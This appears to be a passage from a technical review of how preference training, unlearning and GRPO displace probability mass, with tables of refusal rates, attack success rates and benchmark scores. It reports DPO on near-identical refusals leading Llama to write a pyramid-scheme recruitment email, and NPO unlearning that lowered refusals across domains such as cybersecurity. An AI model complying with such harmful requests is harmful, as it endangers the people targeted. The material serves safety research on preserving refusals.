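Both responses were refusals for over 70 percent of the prompts. The researchers trained each model on its own pairs for one epoch, or about 12 updates, with batches of 32 pairs and $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows the results on the training prompts.

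| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Non-refusals before | Non-refusals after | Change in chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | 19.5% | 45.2% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | 25.6% | 66.6% | −48.1 |

Refusal rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. A refusal rate counts refusals in any wording, so the drop shows that refusals as a group lost probability mass, which the log-probability of one chosen refusal can't show.

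One prompt asked Llama for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both sampled responses were refusals, but after DPO the model wrote the email. The chosen response began "I cannot write an email" and the rejected one began "I can't help you with a pyramid scheme".

PairRM might have caused the problem by ranking softer refusals higher, but picking the chosen response at random in such cases gave similar results. The failure also occurred with IPO.

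The size of the drop may depend on how hard the researchers trained. They tried five learning rates and kept the largest stable one, 50 times the rate in their single-prompt experiments. Because both responses are samples from the reference model, the KL identity for such pairs gives a rough estimate of how far the model moved. Llama's chosen responses lost 48 nats on average and its rejected ones must have lost more, so the KL divergence was probably above 48 nats per prompt, a very large change for 12 updates.

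### Why refusals fall as a group

When both responses are refusals, the DPO loss doesn't reward refusing. It only rewards a wider gap between two ways of refusing.

In the pyramid-scheme pair, both responses begin with "I", so DPO's upward and downward pushes on that word cancel. The next words, "cannot" and "can't", resemble "No" and "Never", so subtracting one unembedding from the other probably removes most of the meaning of refusal. DPO then lowers the probability of the rest of the rejected refusal. The contexts there closely resemble those in other refusals, so the hidden states are probably similar, and the other refusals become less likely too.

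The upward push on the chosen refusal spreads in the same way. The downward push wins if the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer.

This doesn't yet explain why the model complies. When a response loses probability on the words after "I cannot", that probability can only go to other text beginning with "I cannot", and most of that text also refuses. To write the email, the model has to start differently, in this case with "Subject:". The direct updates to the probability of "I" cancel, so "I" must lose probability through shared weights, from updates at later positions or on other prompts. Once refusals become less likely, the probability naturally moves to compliance, because developers have trained these models to follow instructions.

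This account fits the results, but one finding complicates it. Refusal rates fell when Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained them only on pairs of non-refusals. If mass simply moved to the opposite kind of answer, training on pairs of non-refusals should have made refusals more common. There are many ways to comply, so mass that leaves one compliant answer can go to another, but this doesn't explain why refusals lost mass.

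### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tested three changes to the training:

- **Filtering.** They kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, meaning those whose two responses the model represents least alike.
- **A likelihood term.** They added the ordinary training loss on the chosen response.
- **Human-labelled pairs.** They replaced the models' own responses with SORRY-Bench responses from a variety of other models, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal.

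| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rise |
| DPO with likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

All three methods prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the likelihood term did, even though the researchers had chosen that term's weight to maximize refusals on the training prompts.

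Filtering made refusals more common even though it made the chosen responses much less likely. Their lost probability mass presumably went to differently worded refusals. A fall in the chosen response's log-probability therefore doesn't show whether displacement is harmful.

The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, less than one batch, so one epoch was a single update. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but it can't easily explain why they rose. The comparison doesn't include a run on 18 random pairs, which would have helped separate the effect of choosing better pairs from the effect of training less. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more.

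Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each, so filtering mostly favours mixed pairs. The human-labelled pairs are all mixed. Training on them worked even though other models wrote the responses, which suggests that a clear contrast between responses can matter more than on-policy data. However, this training used a learning rate five times lower than ordinary DPO, so the comparison isn't exact.

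Some developers filter by quality scores instead. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling several responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. For safety data, a judge scores each response from 1 to 5, and the developers keep a pair only if the best response scores above 3 and the scores differ by at least one point. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) likewise removes pairs if the responses differ little in safety or the chosen response is unsafe. Either rule should remove most pairs of equally safe refusals and pairs of harmful responses. Neither rule accounts for how similarly the model represents the responses, so two similar refusals with different scores could still pass.

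Filtering also discards whatever the model could learn from comparing two similar responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* proposes another way to use these pairs. Its method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. A change that lowers both probabilities therefore doesn't count as an improvement.

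### Losing refusals in other domains

A developer may also suppress refusals on purpose, for example to let a cybersecurity tool answer questions that a general assistant would decline. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B unlearn refusals in one domain, and measured refusals in six others.

The table shows refusal rates, in percent, when the target was physical safety. The retain data contained ordinary harmless examples and refusals from the other domains. For bias and toxicity, an answer counts as a refusal if a judge finds no biased or toxic content in it.

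| Domain | Mistral before | Mistral after | Mistral with retain data | Qwen before | Qwen after | Qwen with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |

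Cybersecurity refusals fell almost as far as they did when cybersecurity was the target. Retain data restored them completely in Mistral but only about halfway in Qwen. It restored less than a third of the lost score on bias in either model. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only about one point in Mistral and less in Qwen, so a capabilities test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

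Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had narrower effects. It lowered Mistral's physical-safety refusals from 94 to 64 percent and Qwen's from 98 to 91 percent, but most other domains changed little. In Mistral, the internal direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the representations of physical-safety prompts, while the direction for physical safety overlapped with all the other domains. This fits the idea that the side effects depend on this similarity, but two target domains are too few to establish it.

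The model refuses less in other domains because the training generalizes across prompts. Training on physical safety changes shared weights, which moves probability mass from refusals to other answers within each hacking prompt. No mass moves from physical safety prompts to hacking prompts, because probabilities sum to one separately for each prompt.

This kind of generalization can occur without a negative gradient. When Mushtaq and colleagues instead fine-tuned Mistral on compliant answers about physical safety, cybersecurity refusals fell to 17 percent and the bias score to 45 percent. The negative gradient matters more on the target prompts, where NPO lowers the probability of a refusal without specifying a replacement.

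That replacement can be another refusal. In one configuration, Qwen began refusing in code instead of ordinary sentences. When asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, it wrote a Python function that returned "False". When asked about putting a fork in a wall socket, it produced a web server's "403 Forbidden" message. Like the paraphrases that leaked after unlearning, these responses expressed the same meaning in a different form.

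### When displacement is likely to do harm

These experiments and the single-token cases suggest three conditions that make a harmful outcome more likely.

A request for a recipe has many good answers that differ in content and wording, so probability mass that leaves one can easily move to another. A dangerous request has few acceptable answers, mostly refusals that resemble each other. An update that makes one refusal less likely can therefore make nearly all of them less likely.

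Probability mass can land on harmful answers when the two responses in a training pair are nearly identical. If both responses refuse, the model learns little from the contrast between them about whether to refuse. This condition has the best experimental support, since Razin and colleagues prevented the harm by changing the pairs.

Harmful answers were already a strong runner-up before DPO, when Llama complied with about a quarter of the requests. If we treat the average rates as those of a single prompt, its odds of complying rose from 0.34 to 1.99, a factor of 5.8. The same factor would raise a compliance rate of 1 percent to 5.5 percent, and a rate of 0.1 percent to only 0.6 percent.

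As a model becomes safer, two responses sampled from it are more likely to be near-identical refusals. If a model refuses every prompt at the same rate, two independent responses are both refusals 56 percent of the time when that rate is 75 percent, and 90 percent of the time when it is 95 percent. Repeated rounds of on-policy safety training would therefore produce more uninformative pairs, but each update that moved probability to harmful answers would start from a lower rate of compliance. Moderately safe models, such as the two that Razin and colleagues used, may be the most vulnerable.

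In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who proposed combining NPO with refusal training, the runner-up was itself the rejected response. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B with DPO on refusals paired with harmful answers, plus ordinary training on harmless data. After a harmful opening, the models gave the words of a refusal less probability than they had before training. Most attacks nevertheless succeeded less often. Against Llama, the success rate fell from 55 to 21 percent for an attack that starts the model's answer with harmful text, and from 31 to 13 percent for one that adds an optimized string to the prompt. Attacks spread over several turns still succeeded 52 percent of the time.

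The displaced mass therefore didn't simply go to harmful answers, whose probability DPO was also lowering. The researchers suspect that it shifted towards text unlike the training data. This shift may also have hurt the model in other ways, since Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 53.6 to 47.8 percent.

### How much this matters in ordinary preference training

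Razin and colleagues cite the successful use of DPO in many instruction-following models as a sign that displacement is often benign in general training. They don't claim that the refusal failure is universal.

Lower likelihood can even accompany better answers. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with lower likelihood on the tracked responses tended to give more diverse outputs and, early in training, to win more comparisons. Later, too much diversity made performance worse, and models with higher likelihood did better at factual recall. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that displacement causes the improvement.

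If displacement did serious damage in general training, methods that prevent it should clearly outperform DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence that displacement is harmless, because the strict correction can hide small improvements.

General benchmarks can also miss the damage, because few of their prompts make compliance harmful. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning and measured its refusals before and after ordinary DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Refusals of harmful requests fell by an average of 32 percentage points across three tests, with the largest drop being 52 points. The average drop was 24 points when the last 500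 million tokens of pretraining were safety text instead of web text.

This finding suggests that general preference training can be harmful, but it doesn't show that displacement is the cause. UltraFeedback mostly rewards helpful answers, so the model may have generalized from being helpful to complying with harmful requests. Refusals also fell when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, which uses no preference pairs, on greatest-common-divisor problems. Training on a narrow task can evidently weaken refusals without contrasting similar responses.

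The evidence for harmful displacement comes from small models. Razin and colleagues used models of 2 and 8 billion parameters for the refusal experiment, and Mushtaq and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models for unlearning. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the refusal experiment on a larger model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites the refusal result as motivation but evaluates its own method mainly on general benchmarks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* studies DPO with a likelihood term, which largely prevents the chosen response from losing probability, and leaves open what would happen without that term.

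## Reinforcement learning that penalizes wrong answers

Unlike preference training, which needs pairs of responses, reinforcement learning for reasoning lowers the probability of the model's own wrong answers. Researchers disagree about where that probability mass goes. Some find that penalizing wrong answers keeps a model's solutions varied, while others say the same penalty concentrates mass on a few solutions.

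### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Policy-gradient methods raise a model's expected reward using the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The model samples an answer $y$, and the update changes the answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward $r$, so a negative reward produces a negative gradient.

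Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and compares each one with the rest. It replaces the reward with an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

so training pushes answers above the group average up and those below it down. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and a fraction $c$ of the group is correct. A correct answer then has the advantage $\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{c/(1-c)}$. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are correct, the single wrong answer gets −2.65. GRPO therefore penalizes a wrong answer most strongly on problems that the model usually solves. When all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

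GRPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. With a typical limit of 0.2, GRPO stops pushing down the probability of a token in a wrong answer once it has fallen to 80 percent of its value at sampling time. The limit works somewhat like the weight in NPO, but it resets with each batch.

### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models only by rewarding their correct answers (positive sample reinforcement) and others only by penalizing their wrong ones (negative sample reinforcement), to separate the two effects. Most of their results come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset with eight answers per problem.

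They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows whether the model can find a solution given many attempts. PPO, also in the table, is an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
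|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, correct ones weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone improved accuracy on MATH almost as much as GRPO did, although no update directly raised the probability of a correct answer. It also left pass@256 unchanged, while training on correct answers alone lowered it by 5.7 points. The differences on AIME 2025 are less reliable because that contest has 30 problems, so the gain from 46.7 to 53.3 is two problems.

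The entropy of the model's predictions stayed close to its starting level under negative-only training. It dropped quickly under positive-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, turned off. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, close to the 94.5 it achieves with thinking on. Positive-only training didn't improve the score. The penalties apparently moved probability mass to reasoning that the model had already learned but didn't use with thinking off.

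Their explanation is the softmax result from earlier. On average, penalizing a token $y$ raises the logit of every other token $v$ in proportion to $\pi_y \pi_v$, so tokens that were already likely get the largest increase. When the model does sample $y$, the update is not scaled down by $\pi_y$, because the training loss divides the token's current probability by its probability at sampling time.

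Performance declined noticeably after several hundred steps of negative-only training, but not when correct answers kept a weight of 0.1. The experiments covered only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics before this training.

### The case that penalties narrow the distribution

*Anchored Policy Optimization* starts from the same product of probabilities but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that penalties concentrate probability further on the leading token, because that token gets the largest increase. Correct alternatives lose mass whenever training rewards some other answer, and penalties return little of it. The model then samples these alternatives less often, so training has fewer chances to restore them.

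The paper compares its proposed remedy with GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores, with $k = 256$ on three benchmarks and $k = 16$ on the other two.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | Anchored method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | 22.4 | 42.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@k | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | 27.7 | 48.7 | 50.7 |
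| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@k | 77.0 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | pass@1 | 18.8 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | pass@k | 55.1 | 43.8 | 47.1 |

GRPO lowered pass@k only slightly in the Qwen models but by more than 11 points in Llama. GRPO also rewards correct answers, so this doesn't show that penalties caused the drop. The paper's closest test of the penalties is a baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B that follows Zhu and colleagues. It reached a pass@k of 77.4, above both GRPO and the untrained model.

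When the model makes an error, the remedy lowers the probability of the wrong token and directs the freed mass by raising the total probability of the other tokens among the reference model's top eight. It uses eight because these tokens included the correct next token 97.5 percent of the time on 1,000 MATH problems, compared with 83.8 percent for the single most likely token. Lowering the wrong token's probability without explicitly raising that of the others reduced average accuracy from 50.7 to 48.9.

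Within the top eight, though, the pull still puts the most probable member further ahead of the others, because the gradient of a sum of probabilities raises each member's logit in proportion to its current probability. The method mainly prevents mass from leaving the set.

*SPS* also attributes poor exploration to squeezing. It trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO on 3,000 to 10,000 problems and measured pass@128 on five sets of contest problems. The averages over the five sets are as follows.

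| Model | Training problems | Before training | GRPO | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3,000 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 42.0 |
| 1.5B | 5,000 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 45.3 |
| 1.5B | 10,000 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B | 3,000 | 34.7 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| 7B | 5,000 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 48.7 |
| 7B | 10,000 | 34.7 | 47.3 | 51.3 |

GRPO made pass@128 worse in the 1.5B model and much better in the 7B model. The researchers suggest that the 1.5B model starts with a more peaked distribution, which GRPO sharpens further. But the untrained 7B model scored below the 1.5B model, so something basic, such as the format of its answers, may have lowered its score. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, the same untrained 7B model solved 13.7 percent of AIME 2024 problems on a single try, compared with 3.8 percent in *SPS*. Part of the 7B model's gain from GRPO may therefore come from fixing that problem.

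The SPS method alternates GRPO with short rounds of ordinary training on the model's own answers, favouring unlikely ones. These rounds use a learning rate one thousandth of GRPO's, so their direct effect on the weights should be small. None of the experiments trained on wrong answers alone, so they can't separate the effect of penalties from that of rewards.

### What the average penalty does

Both sides rely on the same formula, and a calculation can show when each is right. Treat every complete answer as a single item with its own free logit, and give correct answers a reward of 0 and wrong ones a reward of −1. If a problem has one wrong answer, with probability $w$, the average update changes the log-probability of any correct answer $j$ by

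$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \eta\, w\,(p_j + w - S),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $S$ the sum of the squared probabilities. This is the earlier result for a single negative update, multiplied by $w$ because the model writes the wrong answer only that often. The table applies it to two problems, with changes in units of $\eta$.

| Problem | Answer | Probability | Change in log-probability | Change in mass |
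|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unsolved | Correct, leading | 0.3 | +0.264 | +0.079 |
| Mostly unsolved | Correct, rarer | 0.1 | +0.144 | +0.014 |
| Mostly unsolved | Wrong | 0.6 | −0.156 | −0.094 |
| Mostly solved | Correct, leading | 0.8 | +0.024 | +0.019 |
| Mostly solved | Correct, rarer | 0.1 | −0.046 | −0.005 |
| Mostly solved | Wrong | 0.1 | −0.146 | −0.015 |

Both correct answers gain when the wrong answer dominates, as Zhu and colleagues would expect. If the model already solves the problem 90 percent of the time, the leading correct answer gains and the rarer one loses, which is consistent with the squeezing papers. Sampling from the model reduces this loss to 0.046, from 0.46 with a fixed dataset.

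GRPO removes some of that protection because it divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. That deviation is 0.3 in the second problem, so with large groups the rarer answer loses about 0.15.

These figures describe one small step with free logits, so they leave out the weights that answers share.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, derived a formula that provides a check. It gives the change in the total probability of correct tokens after one step with $N$ samples, and with free logits it applies to complete answers as well:

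$$\Delta Q_+ = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c - S_R)\,Q_- A_2 + (S_R - R_w)\,Q_+ B_2 + S_R\,(Q_+ U_- - Q_- U_+)\Big].$$

Here $Q_+$ and $Q_-$ are the total probabilities of correct and wrong answers, and $R_c$ and $R_w$ are their rewards. $A_2$ and $B_2$ are the sums of squared probabilities over the correct and wrong answers in the sample, and $U_+$ and $U_-$ are the same sums over the correct and wrong answers outside the sample. $S_R$ is the sum of the sampled answers' probabilities, each multiplied by its reward.

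If the sample contains every answer, the last term vanishes. With $R_c = 0$, $R_w = -1$ and the factor $1/N$ omitted, the formula then gives $0.0936\eta$ for the mostly unsolved problem and $0.0146\eta$ for the mostly solved one, which matches the table. The total probability of a correct answer rises in both problems, even though the rarer correct answer in the second loses probability.

The last term can reverse this. For example, a correct answer might have probability 0.3 and two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.1, with only the 0.1 answer in the sample. Penalizing that answer squeezes probability towards the dominant wrong answer, which gains $0.0144\eta$, while the correct answer loses $0.0018\eta$, again leaving out $1/N$.

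This extreme case is rare, since eight samples miss an answer of probability 0.6 less than once in a thousand groups. Samples miss moderately unlikely answers more often. With $N$ samples, an answer of probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ to the missing sums on average, which is largest at $p = 2/(N+2)$. Increasing $N$ from 16 to 512 makes this maximum about 900 times smaller.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend sampling many more answers per problem. They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose mathematics score had stalled at 61.7 after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Another 134 hours of training with 16 samples per problem raised the score to 62.0, while 123 hours with 512 samples instead raised it to 62.9.

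They also ran a simulation in which, with enough samples, *every* correct token gained probability. The mostly solved problem above shows that this isn't guaranteed. In the simulation, the correct tokens started out almost equally likely, so when their total probability rose, nearly every one of them gained.

### Why rewards and penalties still differ

The probabilities of correct and wrong answers sum to one, so lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for correct ones by the same amount. The two objectives that Zhu and colleagues compared therefore have identical gradients in any network, as long as the gradient averages over all the answers the model could give. The large differences in their results must come from what this average leaves out, such as the small number of samples, the reuse of samples over several updates and the averaging of the loss over each answer's length.

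Random sampling probably explains much of the loss of diversity under positive-only training. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the model never gets it wrong. About 17 percent of groups of eight sampled answers contain only the first answer, and training on those groups makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Groups in which the second answer is overrepresented have the opposite effect. These effects cancel on average, but over many updates chance can leave one answer much more likely than the other. Negative-only training and GRPO make no update on such a problem. Positive-only training also produced the largest share of problems where all eight answers were correct, so a growing share of its updates came from this random variation.

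Negative-only training has the opposite weakness. If all eight answers are wrong, it keeps lowering their probability, while GRPO makes no update. These extra updates may contribute to the decline of negative-only training after several hundred steps.

For a single problem, pass@k equals $1-(1-Q_+)^k$, where $Q_+$ is the total probability of a correct answer. A rarer correct answer can therefore lose mass without lowering pass@k, as long as the other correct answers gain at least as much. A fall in average pass@256 means that some problems have become nearly unsolvable for the model. For example, suppose the model solves two problems with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02. If training changes these to 0.9 and 0.001, average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.45, while average pass@256 falls from 0.997 to 0.61.

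### Which tokens the penalty hits

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested how a token's probability changes the effect of penalizing it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and multiplied the weight of selected tokens by 5 or 0.2. Stronger penalties on the most probable 20 percent of tokens in wrong answers raised the model's entropy, while stronger penalties on the least probable 20 percent lowered it. This agrees with the softmax calculation, in which suppressing a likely token spreads probability mass out and suppressing an unlikely one concentrates it.

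Rewards had the opposite effect. Entropy fell faster when the researchers strengthened the reward for likely tokens in correct answers, and rose when they strengthened the reward for unlikely tokens.

Tang and colleagues used this pattern to design A3PO. Early in training, it gives extra weight to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in correct ones, then gradually phases this out. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.4 across five benchmarks with A3PO, up from 36.3 with DAPO, and two other models gained 3.3 and 4.6 points. Keeping the extra weight for too long made training collapse.

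They also repeated the negative-only experiment on these three models, with less encouraging results:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, and its pass@32 was comparable to DAPO's.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, got worse.
- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters.

The researchers attribute the garbled text to training that repeatedly removes probability mass from likely tokens, which gradually makes irrelevant ones more probable. Positive-only training failed differently on Qwen3-8B-Base, which learned to guess answers without working through the problem. Penalties alone evidently move mass to good alternatives only if the model already has them and training stops early enough.

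### Correct answers that share steps with wrong ones

A wrong solution can consist mostly of correct steps, but GRPO gives every token in it the same negative advantage. As with likelihood displacement in DPO, this can leave the log-probability of correct answers lower, or barely higher, after training. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this effect lazy likelihood displacement in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*.

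For each problem, the researchers had a model write eight answers and kept the problem only if some answers were correct and some were wrong. They then made a single GRPO update on that problem, recorded the change in the average log-probability of the correct answers, and restored the original weights before the next problem. The models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

For many problems, the correct answers gained little probability, and in DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model a significant share lost probability. Removing the penalties usually made the gains much larger, sometimes several times as large. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, some correct answers gained less without the penalties.

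A larger gain on these answers isn't necessarily better, because the test used the same answers as the update. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 on five benchmarks after full training without penalties, compared with 41.1 for GRPO.

The problems with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. A correct solution lists the primes, lists the odd numbers and counts nine in common. The wrong solution follows the same steps but leaves out 29 at the end and counts eight.

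If all eight answers begin with exactly the same words and every token has equal weight, the penalties can't directly lower the probability of that opening, because GRPO's advantages sum to zero and the increases and decreases cancel. The harm comes from steps that are similar but not identical, where a penalty on one also lowers the probability of the other through shared parameters.

Deng and colleagues extended Razin and colleagues' theorem on hidden states to groups of answers. From it they derived a score for each token $k'$ in a wrong answer:

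$$s_{k'} = \sum_i \sum_k \alpha_{k,k'}\; h_{i,k} \cdot h_{k'}.$$

The sum runs over all tokens $k$ of all correct answers $i$. As in that theorem, the vectors $h$ are hidden states and $\alpha_{k,k'}$ compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions. Penalizing a high-scoring token should hold back the probability of the correct answers. In the primes problem, high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

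A related score for whole problems predicted the effect fairly well. Among 57 problems for the DeepSeek model, half of the ten with the highest scores were also among the ten with the smallest gains. A random ranking would match 17.5 percent on average.

The remedy, called NTHR, reduces the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the correct answers support one another, so it varies by problem. In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens increased the gains of correct answers on every problem. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less.

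The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after full training.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The improvements are consistent but come from few problems. For the 3B model, the whole gain comes from AMC, a benchmark of 40 problems, where NTHR solved five more than GRPO. The model's scores on two of the larger benchmarks fell. NTHR clearly protects the likelihood of correct answers, but the evidence that this makes models better at mathematics is weaker.

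### Collapse in search agents

Shared steps are more common when a model uses tools. A search agent writes a query, reads the retrieved documents, and then either searches again or answers. A good first query can easily precede a wrong answer, and GRPO then penalizes the query too.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Training collapsed within 300 steps in all four models, and the reward dropped to zero.

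In the run described in detail, the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat at first while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the likelihood fell slowly even though the reward kept rising. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply and the gradients became very large.

Meanwhile, the first queries in wrong responses improved. By step 140, about 60 percent of them retrieved the same documents as a query from a correct response, so the researchers counted them as correct. The likelihood of first queries also fell faster than that of the text after the search results. When the researchers repeated the single-update test on checkpoints from steps 120 to 140, correct responses lost probability on more than half of the questions.

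Deng and colleagues call this a death spiral. Penalties make good queries less likely, and low-probability tokens produce larger gradients, so later penalties do more damage. Search results add to the problem because the model didn't write them, and it assigns lower probability to its own words that follow them.

This process scattered the probability mass, unlike squeezing. Entropy rose slowly at first and then sharply before the collapse, and the models began to generate random, meaningless tokens. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so longer responses can't explain the rise in entropy.

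Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when a response with an average or better reward becomes less likely. It compares each token's log-probability with its value under the model that wrote the response:

$$\Delta_k = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k).$$

If the $\Delta_k$ terms for a query or an answer add up to a positive number, the penalty is the sum of the positive terms. Otherwise, the penalty is zero. For one 3B model, a penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it.

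The next table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks. Because ordinary GRPO collapses, its scores are published results from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | 39.6% | 48.3% |

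The 3B base model tended to search only once. Weakening the LLDS penalty on final answers encouraged it to search more, and its score rose to 44.0 percent.

These large gains don't prove that displacement starts the collapse, because LLDS also limits how far each batch can move the model, which could help against other causes of instability. Other researchers attribute the instability to small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. PPO is comparatively stable on the same task even though it also penalizes wrong answers. It estimates an advantage for each token, so it can in principle avoid penalizing a good query that precedes a wrong answer.

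## How to measure where the mass went

Most experiments so far track responses the researchers already had, such as a chosen answer or a sentence the model was trained to forget. When those responses lose probability, this tracking doesn't show which other responses gained it. For a single token, researchers can account for all the probability, but for whole responses they have to estimate where it went by sampling.

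### Exact accounting for one token

Anyone with the weights can record a model's next-token probabilities for the same text before and after training, then subtract the first set from the second. The changes sum to zero, and the sum of the gains is the total mass that moved. In the earlier four-token example, when the training step suppressed the token with probability 0.01, the most likely token gained 0.103, equal to the combined losses of the other three.

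With a real vocabulary, it is best to sort the tokens by their change in probability mass. A token that rises from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-6}$ gains 6.9 nats, which would put it near the top of a list sorted by change in log-probability, but it has gained only about a millionth of the total probability.

The account is exact only for the text that precedes the token. Every response has a first token, so an account made at that position covers all responses. Later in a response, a change counts in proportion to the probability of the text before it. If 0.50 of the mass moves after an opening that the model writes once in a thousand tries, only 0.0005 of the total has moved.

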